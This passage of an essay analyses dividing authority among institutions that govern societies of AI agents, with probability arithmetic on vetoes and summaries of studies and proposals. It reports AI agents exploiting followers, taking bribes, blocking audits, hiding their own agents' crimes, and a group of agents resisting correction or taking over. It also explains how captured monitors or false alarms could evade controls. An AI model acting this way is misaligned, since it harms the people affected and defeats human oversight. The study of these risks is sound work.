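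Better reasoning offers only limited protection when votes can be bought, because a buyer with most of the tokens wins however well the other voters understand the proposal. An AI delegate may also risk less by taking a bribe than a person whose career is at stake, unless its owner is liable for what it does.

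## Dividing authority among several institutions

The councils at Compound and ENS can cancel decisions but not make them. Divided authority applies this separation of powers to a whole system of rules. One body writes the rules, another enforces them and a third hears complaints, so capturing one body is not enough to control the whole system.

### The argument and its assumptions

The case for dividing authority has four steps:

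1. A group of agents can do harm even if each of its members behaves well.
2. Preventing this takes institutions that govern how the agents deal with one another.
3. Any single institution can make mistakes or fall under the control of those it should restrain.
4. A society of agents should therefore divide power among several bodies and let people challenge their decisions.

The first step has good support. For example, groups of language models developed preferences that none of their members had shown at first. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring that the whole system is safe.

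The second step holds only in some settings, because repeated dealings sometimes sustain cooperation without an institution, especially between two agents. The third step is hard to dispute, since a single dishonest record-keeper in the simulated town was able to hide its own agents' crimes.

The fourth step also requires that the bodies do not all fail at once and that their checks prevent more harm than they cause by blocking good decisions.

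### Madison's branches and the Ostroms' many centres

James Madison, who helped draft the United States Constitution, defended it in *The Federalist*, essays published in 1787 and 1788. He wrote that one body holding all legislative, executive and judicial power was "the very definition of tyranny". But he thought written limits on each branch would not be enough, because an ambitious legislature could ignore them.

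Madison wanted each branch to have the means and a motive to resist the others. A president can veto a bill that takes away presidential powers, and will want to, because people in office like to keep their power. The branches therefore have to overlap, since a president with no part in making laws would have no veto.

AI agents may lack the motive to defend the independence of the institutions they run. An agent that runs a court will defend the court's independence only if its training or instructions lead it to. An agent trained to defer to a group might give way at the first objection.

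Polycentric governance spreads power among several overlapping authorities. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren wrote about American cities that were governed this way, with dozens of local governments. Reformers wanted to merge these governments, but the three argued that keeping them separate could work well because different services suit areas of different sizes. Elinor Ostrom later found that small police departments were often better at patrolling neighbourhoods, while larger ones were better placed to run crime laboratories.

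Madison's scheme divides different powers among several institutions that govern the same people, who rely on one institution to block another. In a polycentric system, several institutions may do similar jobs for different people, who can protect themselves by moving from one to another.

### Leaving as a check on power

The threat of leaving works only if the leader would be worse off without those who left. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) calculates when the threat is strong enough. In its model, an agent on its own loses 1 point a round running its affairs. Agents that form a group under a leader split that loss equally, but each follower also loses 0.6 points a round by giving up control. A follower in a group of two would lose 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 points, more than it loses alone. In a group of three it loses about 0.93, so three is the smallest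 group worth joining.

The leader can also exploit a follower by taking 0.4 points a round from it for five rounds, after which the follower leaves. With a 99% chance of each further round, this earns the leader about 1.96 points. The leader then has to pay a larger share of the group's costs from that point on:

- In a group of seven, the leader's share rises from 1/7 to 1/6, which costs it about 2.26 points in the long run.
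- In a group of eight, its share rises from 1/8 to 1/7, which costs it only about 1.70 points.

A self-interested leader will therefore treat members fairly in a group of up to seven, but not in a larger one. Thirty agents need to form at least five groups for the threat of members leaving to keep every leader fair.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each simulation lasted 20 periods, and agents could change groups between periods. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups had between three and seven members. But the groups kept growing, breaking up and re-forming, and some reached 14 members.

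In simulations, having several leaders did not protect followers from exploitation. When all the agents started out independent, leaders exploited followers 42% of the time after the first period and took 92% of the gains from sharing costs. When all the agents started under one leader, exploitation rose to 53% and followers ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed independent.

One reason is that the calculation assumes nobody replaces a follower who leaves, but leaders in the simulations could recruit replacements. Agents could see who belonged to each group but not how its leader had treated others. A public record of leaders' conduct, which the experiment did not include, might have made leaving a stronger threat.

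In the same situations, the larger GPT-6 Sol started exploiting followers in 42% of leaders' decisions, compared with 32% for Luna. In cases where only Sol did so, its explanations focused on how new followers would replace those who left.

### What a veto costs

Suppose a decision takes effect only if three bodies all consent, and a hostile group has a 10% chance of capturing each one. If the captures are independent, the group has a 0.1³ = 0.1% chance of controlling all three. If any attack that captures one body also captures the other two, the chance is still 10%, and the second and third bodies add no protection.

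Partial overlap is nearly as damaging. If half of each body's risk comes from a shared cause, such as a flaw in a model that all three use, the chance of losing all three is about 5%, and adding a fourth body would hardly lower it.

Honest bodies also make mistakes. If each of the three wrongly blocks 10% of good decisions, independently of the others, requiring all three to approve blocks 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of good decisions. The table compares this with other rules, assuming that captured bodies approve all bad decisions and the others reject them all.

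| Approvals needed | Bad decisions that pass | Good decisions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three institutions stops more bad proposals and blocks fewer good ones than relying on a single institution. Requiring all three approvals stops another 2.7% of bad proposals but blocks another 24.3% of good ones. If good and bad proposals are equally common, the third approval is worthwhile only when passing a bad proposal does more than nine times as much harm as blocking a good one. If only one proposal in ten is bad, passing it must do more than 81 times as much harm.

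Unanimity therefore makes sense for rare, irreversible decisions, such as giving an agent control of weapons. It may be better to let any one body order an emergency stop, since pausing an agent by mistake usually does little harm. Requiring unanimity also makes obstruction easier. The hostile group has a 27.1% chance of capturing at least one of the three bodies, which could then block every reform, including its own replacement.

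Vetoes can hurt the performance of a team of agents. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* modelled seven teams on historical governments and gave them 23 tasks, such as managing calendars and drafting emails. The team based on the United States government had five reviewers in a row, and a rejection by any of them ended the task. If each reviewer wrongly rejected 10% of good work, only 59% would get through. The team scored 43%, 13% and 51% with three different models, each time below the average for all designs using that model.

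Letting agents revise rejected work was an unreliable remedy. In a design based on China's Tang dynasty, one reviewer sent weak plans back for revision. With one model, this design scored 88%, the highest of any design. With another, the reviewer kept rejecting plans until the agents ran out of steps on 18 of the 23 tasks. Each result comes from a single run. No agent was hostile, so the experiment measured how much vetoes hinder the agents' work but not how well they protect against capture.

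### Proposals for agent economies

Who can make the rules depends partly on how an agent economy comes about. *Virtual Agent Economies* distinguishes economies that people design from those that arise by accident, and closed ones from those whose agents can affect the outside world. The designers of a closed economy can write its rules, decide who may enter, and assign the jobs of detecting breaches, judging disputes and applying penalties. If agents join the human economy, existing legislators, regulators and courts have to do these jobs unless someone creates new bodies.

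In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose safeguards for a designed economy of AI agents. They worry about a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do everything a person can, although no single agent could. Their plan has four layers: rules for the market, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. Licensed auditors and insurers could compete to certify agents.

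Törnberg starts from research on human institutions and derives seven principles:

- Agents that use a shared resource must contribute to it.
- Those who hold authority must answer for their decisions, and others must be able to appeal.
- Separate bodies should do jobs that call for different kinds of judgement.
- Evaluators should work independently and, where possible, use different models.
- The system should reward those who find errors and make it possible to correct them.
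- People should decide the goals and acceptable risks, and agents should decide how to pursue the goals.
- Institutions should test their own rules and revise them.

Törnberg applies most of these principles in MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI researchers. Operators of research agents earn credits when their agents review other papers. The operators then spend these credits to submit their own papers. The journal publishes its rules in a form that software can read and keeps a public log of its decisions.

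Seb Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, would leave much more to bargaining. In his *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, everyone has a personal AI agent that negotiates for them. The agent of a family whose child has asthma might charge diesel lorries for using the family's street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or take another route. Neighbours could form clubs to bargain with a developer, so that no single household could hold out for an absurd price.

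Krier gives the state three jobs that bargaining cannot do. It decides who starts with which rights, for example whether a factory must pay to pollute or its neighbours must pay it to stop. It enforces contracts through courts. It also bans actions too dangerous to have a price, since nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen. Within the law, AI providers set their own terms, and users can customise their agents within those terms.

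*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) follows Madison most closely. Agents propose and vote on laws, which become self-executing contracts on a blockchain. Software carries out the laws, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a registered owner who bears its penalties.

| Proposal | Who makes rules | Who detects breaches | Who judges | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Market designers, standards bodies and governments | Automated monitors and independent human overseers | AI judges, with legal liability behind them | Software that seizes bonds, suspends agents or halts trading |
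| Törnberg, for research | People set goals and limits; a public constitution sets procedures | Reviewers and agents that repeat studies | Editors, with independent appeals | The journal, by withholding credits or editorial posts |
| Krier | The state, then AI providers, users and their clubs | Personal agents and automated auditors | Courts and automated dispute systems | Escrow, backed by the state |
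| Ruan and Zhang | Agents, under a constitution that people write | Monitoring software and human reviewers | People | Software that freezes agents and fines their owners |

Baronchelli takes existing markets as the model because they divide powers among different institutions. In share trading, for example, legislators and regulators make the rules, exchanges and regulators look for suspicious trades, courts hear disputes, and regulators or courts impose penalties. Baronchelli judges any such system by whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach an authority able to remedy the harm.

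These proposals differ on whether to keep the thresholds for investigation secret. Tomašev and colleagues would hide the exact conditions that trigger an investigation, because agents could otherwise stay just below the limit. In the governance graph, every threshold was public so that firms could check how the regulator treated them. Hidden thresholds are harder to evade but harder to challenge, and a captured monitor could change them without anyone noticing. One compromise would be to reveal them to an independent appeals body but not to the agents.

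Most of the proposals also keep some power at the centre. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that someone could capture the infrastructure that enforces their rules and turn it into a weapon. Ruan and Zhang rely on four "clerk" agents that register members, run debates, inspect the process and turn approved laws into code. In their security analysis, they assume that all four are trustworthy. Krier concedes that a government can break its promises because nobody above it can enforce them, and hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking them harder.

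### What experiments have tested

The simulated town is the most direct evidence that dividing authority can help, but its protection against a dishonest organisation came from the experiment's design.

Agents with formally separate powers can still abuse them. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) had agents play institutions such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court in three stylised governments. An AI judge read the transcripts and counted a run as a failure if it found at least one sufficiently serious abuse of power, such as taking bribes or blocking an audit.

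| Form of government | Failed runs, GPT-5 mini | Failed runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Central planning under a strong executive | 7 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Separate branches, modelled on the United States | 9 of 12 | 8 of 10 |
| Elected parliament with a planning commission | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The parliamentary version did best, and it also divided power, with a constitutional court and an independent electoral commission, so the results do not show that separation causes abuse. The version with separate branches also had 28 agents, compared with 21 and 23 in the others, which gave more chances for at least one to misbehave. There were few runs, and four small Qwen models failed in at least 70% of runs under every government. But the experiment shows that giving agents separate titles and powers is not enough to make them check one another.

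Two better tests have no reported results yet. Törnberg proposes giving identical populations of agents different rules, so that any difference in their behaviour must come from the rules. Researchers would measure how much the agents achieve separately from whether they respect human limits, because a rule could improve one and worsen the other.

Ruan and Zhang plan to compare four versions of their system, from no rules to all three branches, with 200 agents sharing a pool of resources. Halfway through, they will add 15 hostile agents, five of which will vote as a bloc. The bloc will submit identical rankings of the proposals, which makes it unusually easy to detect.

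### Gaps, delays and lax regimes

Baronchelli predicts that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly, and that nobody will be able to settle disputes across platforms. If an agent on one platform cheats an agent on another, the victim's platform cannot punish the cheat, and the cheat's platform may have little reason to. If each pair of platforms made its own agreement to settle such cases, ten platforms would need 45 agreements.

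Human institutions have solved a similar problem without a world government. More than 170 states have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts enforce arbitration rulings made in other countries. Platforms could likewise agree to recognise one another's rulings. Victims could still sue an agent's owner in an ordinary court, but only if they can find out who the owner is.

Divided authority may also be too slow. Baronchelli recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged because of automated trading and largely recovered within about half an hour. Three institutions could hardly have met and agreed on a response in that time.

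The institutions could agree on emergency rules in advance and leave software to apply them. Tomašev and colleagues propose a graded response that starts by slowing down individual agents or raising their trading costs, and ends with a halt to all non-essential activity. People would then investigate before trading fully resumed. The software would briefly exercise power without anyone checking its decisions, so an attacker might try to trigger a false alarm while rivals were exposed.

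If agents can choose between institutions, they may choose the laxest. Tomašev and colleagues warn that thorough safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so it could lose business to agents that skip them. Krier is more optimistic about competition and expects users to abandon agents that serve them badly. Being able to switch agents protects users but not the people their agents harm. The phantom bookings in San Francisco got users the tables they wanted, so those users would have had no reason to switch.

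Choice among platforms is therefore safer when every platform must meet a minimum standard. Tomašev and colleagues call for international agreements that leave no safe haven for misaligned agents, and for safety certificates that customers would pay more for. Holding owners liable wherever their agents operate would also make moving to a lax platform less attractive.

### Bodies that run on the same model

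Separate institutions offer little protection if the same model makes decisions for all of them. For example, the same argument could mislead ten courts that run on one model. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish how widely a system spreads authority from how differently its decision-makers behave.

Ruan and Zhang recognise this risk in their own design. Several agents check each piece of work, but if they all use the same model, their mistakes become almost perfectly correlated. A company that secretly altered the model could compromise the lawmakers and the checkers at once. Ruan and Zhang also admit that their system has no defence if most agents turn hostile and the human judges fail as well. The software would then enforce whatever laws the hostile agents passed.

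Using models from several companies helps make the bodies independent, but probably less than it seems, since different models give similar answers to many questions. People could take some of the roles, though they could not review every case. Designers can at least test how independent the bodies are by giving each one the same set of planted bad proposals. If each of three bodies misses 10% of the proposals, and all three miss the same 8%, requiring three approvals lowers the share that gets through from 10% to 8%, whereas independent errors would lower it to 0.1%.

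### When one agent can stop the rest

Another objection is that no division of authority can last once one agent or group of agents becomes strong enough to stop all the others. Courts depend on others to carry out their rulings. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had wrongly imprisoned the missionary Samuel Worcester, but the state kept him in prison until its governor released him the following year. An agent that could defeat everyone else would have no need to obey a court.

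Suppose five bodies start with equal resources, and one increases its resources by 50% a year while the others increase theirs by 20%. The leader overtakes the other four combined in the seventh year, or in the third if its resources double every year. On this view, a plural order eventually becomes a singleton, whatever its written constitution.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a group of agents could rapidly outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist correction. They suggest limiting how much computing power and influence any agent, owner or group can build up, and automatically restricting those whose abilities suddenly jump. The limits would have to cover groups because an owner could get around limits on individual agents by running many small ones.

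Defenders of divided authority can also argue that no single agent is likely to become so much more powerful than the others. Krier expects many specialised models to coexist because using the most powerful one for every task would cost too much. A leading agent may also depend on others for chips, electricity and repairs, which gives them a way to restrain it. But the availability of cheap specialised models does not stop one company from keeping a far stronger model for itself, and an agent that controlled its own factories and power stations would no longer depend on others.

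Handing all power to one body now would not solve the problem, because that body could already stop the rest. The objection better supports setting limits early. In the example where the leader grows by 50% a year, the other four have about six years in which they can still enforce a limit together. That time is of little use if any one of them can veto the limit, or if the leader's growth comes from better algorithms that outsiders cannot see.
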